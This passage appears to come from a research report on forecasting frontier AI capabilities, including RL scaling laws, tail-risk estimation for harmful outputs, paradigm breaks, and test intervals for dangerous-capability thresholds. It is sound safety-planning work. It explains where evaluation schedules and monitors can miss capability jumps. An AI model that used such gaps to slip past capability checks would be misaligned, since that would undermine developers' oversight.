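After one year, the two rates give results 0.34 units apart. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, and that each extra unit multiplies the horizon by about 40 (e^3.69). A forecaster who used the slower rate for a year after the bend would have underestimated the time horizon by a factor of about 3.5. The September 2024 forecast was probably closer, because the line also covered several months of faster progress.

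### What caused the speed-up

The bend came about five months before OpenAI previewed o1, so reasoning models can't have caused progress to speed up in April. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that a later version of the index also began rising faster in April 2024, going from about 8 to about 15 points a year. It says the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster, but in October 2024, after the preview of o1.

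The date of a fitted bend is weak evidence about its cause, though. Suppose ability rose at a steady rate except for one jump in September 2024, and models were spread evenly over time until a year after the jump. The best-fitting line with a single bend can't jump, so it would steepen six months early. An apparent bend in spring 2024 could therefore come from reasoning models that arrived in the autumn.

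Ordinary models may also have been improving faster. Neither version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a reasoning model, but the second, released four months after the first, was 0.16 units better. That is a rate of 0.48 a year, above the average before the bend. One pair of models is very little evidence, and another pair could give a different rate. Both causes may have contributed, and the published index values don't separate them.

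The cause of the faster pace matters for the next forecast, because a pace that came from expanding reinforcement learning might not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months, and in September 2025 it expected such growth to last not much more than another year. After two years, ability would be 0.67 units higher at the faster rate than at the slower one, which is a twelvefold difference in time horizon on the same conversion as before.

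### How soon a change in pace becomes visible

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect such a change from benchmark scores alone, soon after it began. They simulated models and benchmarks, making ability grow faster from a chosen date. One simulation had 600 models over ten years, each scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The method fitted a line with one bend and flagged an acceleration if progress was sufficiently faster after the bend than before.

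With a moderate amount of noise, a doubling of pace was detectable within two to three months when every model sped up. Detection took longer when only a quarter of the models did. Noise had the largest effect, and an eightfold increase in it made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold speed-up was not much easier to detect than a doubling.

The method also raised alarms when nothing had changed. Across artificial datasets with steady growth, the false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress has really sped up, and the method always detects it when it has. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

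0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38) = 0.40

so the alarm is still more likely to be false than true. Ho and colleagues recommend using it as a reason to investigate further.

The real data give less reason for confidence than the artificial data. With a threshold of 2, the method would not have raised an alarm for the 1.95-fold speed-up in 2024. The researchers measured that change using more than a year of later results, so their finding doesn't show that anyone could have detected it in July 2024.

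### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Developers can regain some predictability by fitting new curves to the new kind of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled how the pass rate R rises with the compute C used for reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. These values apply to one starting model and one set of training data.

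Here is a made-up comparison of two training methods that both start at 20% and have B = 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain after 10,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 70% but needs 20,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.)

| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 33% |
| 40,000 | 56% | 57% |
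| 80,000 | 58% | 64% |

A developer who stopped at 10,000 hours would choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues found this pattern when they allowed longer answers during training, which slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling on performance.

Researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare reinforcement learning methods and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. In their largest test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, fitted a performance curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve. The researchers repeated the test with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, using the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict results up to 45,000. In repeated runs of the recipe, the estimated performance ceiling varied by less than 2 percentage points.

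The forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the first half of the 8-billion-parameter run, leaving out only the earliest part, predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%. Leaving out a little more of the early data lowered the predicted ceiling to 74%. The sigmoid predicted a ceiling of 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%.

These successes depended on a stable recipe. The researchers' first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a curve fitted before then would have been useless for predicting a longer run. Small technical choices could also change the ceiling. In an early version, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

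The forecasts were also for problems very similar to the training problems. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems reserved from the same collection. Scores on AIME rose too, but in runs with small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the reserved problems kept rising. An accurate forecast of that pass rate would not have shown that the other scores had stopped improving.

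In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B twice, once on mathematics and once on mathematics and coding. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and extended both runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The curves predicted mathematics and average scores well but were unreliable for coding and planning.

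The researchers compared the sigmoid with a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable, so the early data gave little basis for choosing between them. Afterwards, the mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the mixed run levelled off like the sigmoid.

Reinforcement learning can also disrupt forecasts that rely on many attempts at each problem. After training on mathematics, Qwen solved more AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, but fewer at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. A developer who used repeated sampling to forecast an ability before reinforcement learning would need to measure again afterwards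 how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. Training on the same mathematics problems also changed the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many other tasks, so the effect of such training on a hacking test could be hard to predict.

### From pre-training to the finished model

The reinforcement learning curves start from a model that already exists. To forecast a planned model, the developer also has to know how pre-training affects post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this using chess, because small models can learn it and software can check every move.

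They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then showed the models examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and finally used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move in the solution. For this last stage, they used four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and stopped pre-training at different points to get 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. Their formula for the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt is

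R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the pre-training loss, N is model size, T is the number of pre-training tokens, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score at 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and g gives the points added by each tenfold increase in C.

Suppose one model scores 30% after 10²⁰ FLOP of training and gains 5 points per tenfold increase. A second model, pre-trained on more text, scores 38% and gains 7. A developer who compared them after only 10¹⁸ FLOP would see scores of 20% and 24%, a gap of 4 points, although the gap at 10²⁰ FLOP is 8.

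Shen and colleagues found that models with lower pre-training loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning to −0.99 at 10²⁰. Models that had seen more pre-training tokens also tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.84. When the researchers left out one run at a time, the formula predicted the omitted run well, provided they supplied its measured pre-training loss.

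They also used the formula to estimate how best to divide compute between the two stages, for models with up to 2 billion parameters and total budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP. The predictions agreed closely with the best results from the runs they had, but they didn't train the larger models to check the rest. They describe the relationship as a local trend, which fails on easy puzzles once strong models approach full marks. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern across 14 checkpoints.

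| Forecast | Fitted to | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | first 50,000 GPU-hours | up to 100,000 | close |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | first 16,000 GPU-hours | up to 45,000 | close |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | first 200 steps | up to 350 steps | good for mathematics and averages, unreliable for coding and planning |
| Shen and colleagues, chess | all runs but one | the run left out | good when the pre-training loss is known |

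These extrapolations span much smaller factors than the 1,000 or more in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts. The first three forecasts also extend a run that has already started, so they don't predict a large model from small ones. The chess study comes closest to a new scaling ladder, but nobody has shown that its formula works for a frontier model or a hacking test. Fitting any of these curves requires results from the new training method, which a forecaster in early 2024 would not have had.

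### Two readings of a small miss

The September 2024 forecast can support optimism about extrapolating from trends. It was only slightly low, even though the researchers chose the least favourable moment they could and developers changed how they trained their best models. A forecaster who knew nothing about reasoning models would have had a useful estimate of general ability a year ahead.

But the result is for an average over many benchmarks, and some individual forecasts did worse. The 2025 agent forecasts were 16 points too low on Cybench, and the best mathematics scores at a given amount of pre-training compute kept rising. Errors on different benchmarks can cancel out in an average, but that doesn't help a developer who needs to know when a model can carry out a cyberattack.

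The shift to reasoning models was also a fairly small change in training. Developers still used the Transformer and the same kind of pre-training, and they evaluated the models on mostly the same tests. They also scaled up reinforcement learning in stages, so forecasters saw early results before the larger runs. OpenAI, for example, used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1.

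The next table estimates how far behind a forecast would fall if a new method arrived on top of the usual progress. It uses the average Llama slope, the overall rate of 0.55 units a year, and the conversion to time horizons. The last row uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of an early Transformer's gain over an LSTM at 2023 levels of compute, which is itself a long extrapolation.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Increase in ability | Forecast behind by | Time horizon too low by a factor of |
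|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as estimated for early reasoning models | 0.39 | 8 months | 4 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 17 months | 17 |
| 352, from an LSTM to an early Transformer | 0.99 | 21 months | 38 |

The conversions are rough, and the slope comes from only three model families. Still, a tenfold gain is small enough that a trend by date can recover fairly quickly, especially if the gain arrives in stages, so the second reading seems better supported. The episode is good evidence that a trend in general ability can continue through a gain of about ten times, but it is only one case and provides little evidence about gains of 100 times or more. It does not support forecasts from pre-training compute alone, which would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

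## Checking whether a forecast still applies

A developer or regulator who receives a forecast for a model that has not yet been trained can check how much that model will differ from the ones the forecast is based on. They also have to allow for changes that no check would reveal.

### Listing what has changed

The table lists common differences between a new model and the models used to fit the forecast, and the links in the forecast that each difference could disrupt. It applies to forecasts based on compute, not to trends over time.

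| Change in the new model | From compute to loss or ability | From loss or ability to test score | From test score to real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute, same recipe | if the curve bends | if the curve bends | unlikely |
| New data mix | yes | yes | possibly |
| New architecture | yes | yes | possibly |
| Extra training after pre-training | not the pre-training loss | yes | possibly |
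| Better tools or longer answers | no | yes | yes |
| Learning during use | no | possibly | yes |

The last row comes from a point in Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay about a possible new kind of AI. A system that keeps learning after release might fail a test and later work out how to do the task, so its score would be less useful for predicting what it could eventually do.

A small change in training can change scores a lot. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. It answered 26.5% of the ARC science questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. After they trained it on another 10 billion tokens to handle long texts, it scored 67.2%. A forecaster who had counted this stage as 7% more data would have missed most of the gain. The model may mainly have learned how to answer multiple-choice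 questions, since its average on tests of written answers rose only from 52.6 to 56.0. The team also allowed longer inputs in the second round of tests.

### Predicting a run that already exists

The check that takes the least compute is to leave the largest run out of the fit and predict its result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran a stricter version on two model designs, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3. They fitted a scaling law to each design's runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, froze the fitted numbers, and then trained two larger models of each design.

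| Design | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Error in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2.0 | +0.18% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.4 | +0.31% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.0 | −0.30% |
| OLMo 3 | 9.8 | −0.49% |

These are good predictions, but in both designs the error grew with distance and kept the same sign. Two runs per design are too few to establish a trend, but *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends looking for trends like this because they can reveal a changing slope or floor before a developer commits to a large run.

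A small error in loss can correspond to a larger error in compute. Between the two larger OLMo 3 runs, loss fell by about 0.24 for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the last error in the table is equivalent to misjudging compute by about 12%.

The team then used the frozen Qwen3.5 law outside the conditions it was fitted on. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on about 130 tokens per parameter, compared with about 10 in the longest ladder run at that size, and its learning rate followed a different warm-up schedule. The law predicted too high a loss in all eleven runs, by about 1% on average and 1.5% for the best run. The fact that every error was in the same direction is a clearer warning than the size of the errors. Based on the slope between the two larger Qwen3.5 runs, a 1.5% lower loss corresponds to about 40% more compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 2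 to the log-odds of a hacking score, a forecast of 50% should have been 57%.

A bad prediction doesn't always mean that the recipe has changed, because the formula may be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas on 112 expensive runs left out of the fit. The standard two-variable law had an average error of about 2.3%. The paper's version adds an exponent g that lets model size and data interact:

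L = E + (A/N^p + B/D^q)^g

One formula had an error of 0.6%. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports a similar contrast for another formula, which predicted the loss of a 25.1-billion-parameter model to within 0.47%, although that model was more than ten times larger than any used to fit the formula. A forecaster should therefore try several formulas before concluding that the training recipe caused a forecast to fail.

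Correctly predicting the largest run from smaller ones supports the forecast only for the training recipe those runs share. Even a perfect prediction doesn't show whether the forecast will hold once the developer changes the recipe for the next model.

### Learning from past errors

A backtest across dates, like the one Pimpale and colleagues ran, comes closer to testing continuity. At least one of its test periods should begin just before a known change in training, such as the arrival of reasoning models. Otherwise, it only shows how the method performs when continuity holds.

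The forecaster can also use the errors to build an interval around the forecast. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) does this with conformal prediction, which builds the interval from errors on results that were not used to fit the curve. A common alternative is to resample the data, refit the curve many times and report the spread of its predictions. The paper explains that this interval is too narrow because it covers uncertainty about the curve but not the usual distance between the curve and a new result.

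Suppose a forecaster has 19 past forecasts, each made a year ahead, and sorts their errors in log-odds from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, the forecaster takes the 18th error, because 18 is 90% of 20, which is one more than the number of past forecasts. If that error is 0.7, a new forecast of 20% gets an interval from 11% to 33%.

When a forecaster uses past errors to set the interval around a new forecast, the past forecasts must cover the same length of time as the new one. Errors from three-month forecasts would give too narrow an interval for a two-year forecast. The method also assumes that the new error comes from the same process as the old ones. A new training paradigm would violate that assumption, so the interval wouldn't account for the change, however many past errors the forecaster had.

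Once new models appear, the forecaster can check for under-coverage by counting how many fall outside their intervals. With 95% intervals and 20 models, one miss is normal. Four or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if the models were independent, but versions of the same base model are not. Wide intervals, like those of Cai and colleagues for GPQA and MuSR, weaken the check because a model can improve substantially and still fall inside them. Under-coverage also takes time to detect, and trying to detect a change sooner can produce many false alarms, as in Ho and colleagues' simulations.

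### Training a small ladder with the new recipe

None of those checks uses the new recipe. To test it before the large run, the developer has to train one series of small models with the new recipe and another with the old one, then compare the levels and slopes of the two curves.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) did this for eight designs in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, with ladders from 10¹⁸ to about 10²⁰ FLOP. Their best design starts training as a fairly shallow Transformer and copies some of its layers partway through to become deeper. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, a standard Transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and by 10²⁰ FLOP it needed 1.55 times as much.

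On a second dataset, the fitted curves give an advantage of 1.6 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP. Assuming that the advantage stayed at 1.6 would cause a fairly small error. If the log-odds rise by 2 with each tenfold increase in compute, a forecast of 50% should have been 61%.

Chen and colleagues also trained one larger model of the new design, with 7.4 billion parameters and eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit the curve. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted, and it scored 0.387 on CORE, a collection of language tests, against a forecast of 0.384. This is a useful check of the new design's curve, but it doesn't directly test the gap between the designs, because the standard Transformer's loss at that scale was extrapolated.

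The comparison also depends on tuning each design separately. One of the simpler designs keeps the standard Transformer's size but normalises the signal between groups of layers and adds back an earlier signal. Its better exponent disappeared when the team trained it with the standard Transformer's settings. Reusing old settings saves money, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues allow it when the new architecture is similar to the old one. For a safety check, the saving is hardly worth the risk of hiding a new design's advantage. Their ladder has five compute budgets and could involve at most six model sizes and 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size at each budget. That would use about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.14% of a planned run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

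A difference in slope can also disappear at larger scale. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, curves for different optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters) had somewhat different exponents at small scale but nearly identical ones, about 0.03, at large scale. A comparison of small models could therefore wrongly suggest that a forecast no longer applies.

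The more dangerous error is to miss an advantage that appears only at scales above the largest small run. The crossing-point formula can predict a crossing only if the small runs already show the right slopes. If a new mechanism has no effect below 10²³ FLOP, ladders of runs with and without it can look identical when they stop at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Chen and colleagues found a small-scale example of this when they trained on the same 100 million tokens ten times. They compared ordinary models with looped ones, which reuse some of their layers. Looping brought no improvement at the smallest budget but lowered the loss by 0.11 at the largest. A ladder that stopped at the smallest budget would not have shown this advantage. Neither would a ladder trained on fresh text, where one or two passes through the looped layers were best at every budget. If the large run will repeat data, the small runs therefore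 have to repeat it too.

Two models with the same loss can differ in ability, so the developer also needs to run the hacking test, or an easier version of it, on the new small models.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in a fixed model

Some safety forecasts don't need the training method to stay the same, because they concern a single finished model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted what a model would do when it received many more queries than its developer had tested. For example, a developer who sees no harmful answers to 1,000 queries might want to know whether any will appear in a million.

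A query's elicitation probability p is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Measuring p gives more information than a single answer because a query that the model almost always refuses can still have a small, measurable p. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate them. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel shape for the score

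ψ = −ln(−ln p)

With that shape, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it. If Q(n) is the value of p that one query in n exceeds, then

−ln Q(n) = K / n^γ

where K and γ come from the fitted line. The riskiest query in a set of n should have a probability of about Q(n).

Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 1 in a million of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability threshold has shrunk from −6 to −4, two-thirds of its original size, and the formula multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase in the rarity of the query.

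| Number of queries | Expected risk of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful answers, but could expect a million queries to include one with about a 7% chance of producing a harmful answer.

The main experiments used questions written by another model about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful answer on 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a log scale was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. Theirs were too low 34% of the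 time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

None of these formulas contains training compute, loss or architecture, so the method should also work on a diffusion model or any other system the developer can sample repeatedly. But it requires the model to stay fixed and the later queries to come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that distribution. An attacker who learns which questions work can change the distribution within days. If the developer updates the model, all the probabilities may change, so they have to measure them again.

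*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts in a further test with 7,725 queries, made up of 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests. The test used 30% of the queries for measurement and the rest to represent later use, so the forecasts covered an increase in scale of only 2.3 times. If paraphrases of the same request fell into both groups, the groups were also more alike than test questions and real traffic usually are.

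This method can therefore replace part of a failed scaling forecast once the new model exists. A developer can't use it before training to predict what the model will be able to do, or afterwards to predict what the next model will do.

### Putting doubt about continuity into the number

Even after every check, a forecaster should give some probability to a break in the paradigm. Let q be that probability, p₁ the chance of crossing a capability threshold if continuity holds, and p₂ the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is

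P = (1 − q)p₁ + qp₂

With p₁ = 5%, p₂ = 40% and q = 20%, this is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12

The chance of crossing is 12%, more than twice the original forecast, and two-thirds of it comes from the possibility of a break. More small runs of the old recipe can't reduce that part. Even if they cut p₁ from 5% to 1%, the total would be almost 9%.

The forecaster can estimate p₂ by considering how much extra compute might be needed to match the effect of a break. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% on a hacking test, and the forecast in log-odds is −2.0 with a standard error of 1.2. The chance of reaching the threshold is about 5%. If a new method improves the score as much as ten times the compute would, and each tenfold increase adds 1.7 to the log-odds, the forecast rises to −0.3 and the chance to 40%. A larger break would raise p₂ further.

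| Chance of a break, q | Total if p₂ = 20% | Total if p₂ = 40% | Total if p₂ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8% | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| 40% | 11% | 19% | 27% |

The checks should change q. Suppose a new ladder would run parallel to the old one 90% of the time if continuity holds, but also 50% of the time if it doesn't, because the advantage may begin above the top rung. If the curves turn out parallel, q falls from 20% to

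(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 12%

and the total falls from 12% to about 9%. If they aren't parallel, q rises to 56% and the total to 24%. A reassuring result changes the forecast much less than a worrying one, because small runs can so easily miss a break.

### Whether a new paradigm is coming

The starting value of 20% is a judgement, and researchers disagree about it. Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working out almost anything. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. His main evidence is that people learned farming, science and engineering with one brain design, which is simple enough to fit in the human genome and was not redesigned for each task.

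He guesses that such a system could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022, which would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP if GPT-4 is the comparison. Today's curves from compute to performance would then be "just irrelevant". He also expects little warning. Once the new approach could do anything impressive, researchers might need no more than 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, and the whole change might take less than two years. If he is right, a new ladder wouldn't protect anyone outside the small group with the recipe, because nobody else would know what to test. But much of the argument depends on the claim that language models will stall, which he says he won't defend in the essay.

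Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs, also considers language models a dead end. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his argument that AI needs world models, which predict the results of actions and can therefore plan. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he attributes the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars to language models' weakness with video and other signals from the physical world. He has a financial interest in this view, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build world models. Unlike Byrnes, he expects slow progress. He said in the Brown lecture that within five years people might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

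LeCun's argument has limited relevance to a hacking threshold, because a model can break into a network without being able to drive a car. OpenAI has already rated its Astra model Critical for cyber ability. Language models could fall far short of human intelligence and still cross the thresholds that developers worry about.

The change to world models might also be gradual. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) describes language models as a special case of world models in which the only action is to add another token. Researchers are already trying intermediate designs, such as models that predict several tokens at once or their own next internal state, so a forecaster might be able to refit one link at a time. Dubois also warns that this shift gives up the internet's supply of training text and the close fit between Transformers and tokens, which made language models practical to train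 at scale.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that extrapolating from language models may work even if they aren't the final paradigm. According to the post, developers won't risk a new method while scaling still brings results. If scaling stops working, they will spend a few months trying alternatives they already know about, and progress will resume from where it left off.

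According to the post, a break could come soon. Its estimate uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something T years old will probably last about T more years. In the law's usual form, the chance of it ending within the next t years is t/(T + t). Transformers were nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years and 18% within two. This is a crude way to estimate q, because the only fact about AI it uses is the transformer's age, but it comes close to 20% for a two-year forecast.

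A commenter on Byrnes's essay disputes the claim that there would be little warning, arguing that researchers would probably build weaker, less efficient versions of a brain-like system first. They might also combine these with language models, which would bring the gains into existing trends more gradually. The commenter expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. The commenter also estimates that AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, would have needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human's level to far above the best human's. A gap like that would leave time for tests, unless the developer already had the compute and used it all at once.

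Some abilities that current models lack may arrive without a new paradigm. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that during 2026 and 2027, better use of written notes and long inputs will give current models a useful way to learn from experience. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that methods for updating a model's parameters during use may also be closer than people assume. Either change would mainly affect how test scores relate to danger, because the system in use would differ somewhat from the one evaluators tested.

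The two sides may disagree more about p₂ than about q. Byrnes expects the next paradigm in 5 to 25 years and doubts that it will arrive sooner, so his q for a two-year forecast would be low. But if it did arrive, he would expect AI to cross almost any threshold. With q = 5% and p₂ = 100%, the total in the earlier example is about 10%. Someone who accepts the Lindy estimate of 18%, but thinks progress would continue at the old rate, might set p₂ at 10%, which gives a total of 6%. These numbers are rough translations of their views, and neither side has published them.

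Byrnes thinks language models can't found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. If one did, it would be strong evidence against him. LeCun should lower his confidence if a language model learned to drive or do housework about as quickly as a person. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-authored, proposes measuring progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. That measure would make such comparisons easier.

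The case for continuity would weaken if several developers greatly increased their compute for a year or more with little benefit, and no known alternative restored the trend. It would weaken faster if a small system of another kind learned new tasks with far less compute than a language model, and its advantage grew with each increase in scale. Another year of language models improving on schedule would be much weaker evidence for continuity, because Byrnes also expects them to keep getting better and cheaper before the new paradigm arrives. Since that result is likely on either view, it gives a forecaster little reason to lower q.

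## Using a forecast to set safety margins and test dates

A developer can use a forecast to decide when to test a model, how far below a capability threshold to act, and which safeguards to build first. These decisions have to remain sound if the forecast is off by a typical amount or the new training recipe is better than the developer assumed, but they don't require an exact score.

A developer can decide whether to delay by comparing the harm from an unnecessary delay with the harm from crossing the threshold without safeguards. If the first is a tenth of the second, the developer should delay whenever the chance of crossing exceeds 10%. In the last section's example, the chance was 5% if the training paradigm stayed the same and 12% after allowing for a break, so this developer would go ahead on the first figure and delay on the second.

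### How often to test

Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% on a hacking test, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds of the score. The developer sets an alert score of 20%, at which it will stop training and add safeguards. If a model scores just under 20%, training continues, so the next test has to come before the model can reach 50%.

In log-odds, 20% is −1.39 and 50% is 0, which leaves a margin of 1.39. If m is the margin and s is the rise for each tenfold increase, compute can grow between tests by a factor of

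r = 10^(m/s)

which here is 10^(1.39/2), or 4.9.

That is safe only if the developer measures the score perfectly and only added compute improves it. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 20% has a standard error of 0.18 in log-odds, so the developer should leave a margin of about 0.29 to be 95% sure of not underestimating the model. Better prompts and tools might add another 0.4 before the next test, enough to raise 20% to 27%.

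| Allowances | Margin left for growth | Compute can grow by a factor of | With a recipe twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Measurement error | 1.10 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Measurement error and better tools | 0.70 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The last column applies if the developer switches to a training recipe twice as efficient as the one behind the forecast. The switch has the same effect as doubling compute, so it halves the factor by which actual compute can grow before the next test. In the bottom row, a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would test after about one month instead of seven.

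Once the developer has tested a model made with the new recipe, the score includes the gain, and the interval returns to normal unless the gain grows with scale. The gain grows this way in the earlier example of crossing curves, where the new design's exponent was 1.3 times the old one's. Each tenfold increase would then add 2.6 to the log-odds, and the factor of 2.2 would fall to about 1.9 for every later test too.

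A large gain from a new training method can use up the whole margin at once. A tenfold gain, like the one Epoch AI estimated for early reasoning models, would add 2 to the log-odds and raise a score from 20% to 65%. The new model could cross the threshold with no more compute than the last one, so tests scheduled by compute would miss the change, however closely they were spaced. To detect it in advance, the developer would have to try the new method on a smaller model first.

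Compute also tends to grow in jumps. If the next model will use ten times as much compute as the last, the developer has to test partly trained copies at about 2.2 and 5 times the last model's compute, and then the finished model. These copies tend to score too low because they haven't had post-training or the final lowering of the learning rate, so the developer should complete those steps on each copy before testing it.

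### When to start building safeguards

If effective compute grows by a factor of 7.8 a year, as in the earlier example of a trend over time, the log-odds rise by 2 × log₁₀ 7.8, or 1.78, each year. If a safeguard takes six months to build, the developer has to start when the log-odds are 0.89 below the threshold, which is a score of 29%. If it takes a year, the developer has to start at 14%.

The forecast itself has a standard error of 0.7 one year ahead, so the developer needs a further margin of 1.15 to keep the chance of finishing late to about 5%. It would then have to start at a score of 5%, or ten correct answers out of 200. A training recipe twice as efficient as assumed would cut the time available by about four months.

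The developer should begin with the safeguard that has the earliest deadline for starting work, even if it belongs to a threshold that the model will cross later. Suppose the developer expects its model to cross a biology threshold in 10 months and a hacking threshold in 14. If the biology safeguards take 4 months to build and the hacking safeguards take 12, the developer has to start on the hacking safeguards within 2 months and on the biology safeguards within 6.

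OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, requires a model at the "High" level to have safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the "Critical" level must also have safeguards during development, so the developer needs to know when during training the model might cross that threshold, which can be months before release.

Some safeguards need no forecast because the developer can apply them to every frontier model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) argues for training such models without live internet access. That protection still works if a forecast underestimates a model's capabilities, although OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

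### Test intervals in company policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all set test intervals in effective compute. OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to test its models whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set the interval at a factor of four, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for a factor of six. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning.

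The table applies these intervals to the example above, with a threshold of 50% and no allowance for error. The last column shows the highest alert score that would still give a warning in time.

| Developer | Growth in effective compute between tests | Rise in log-odds | Highest safe alert score |
|---|---|---|---|
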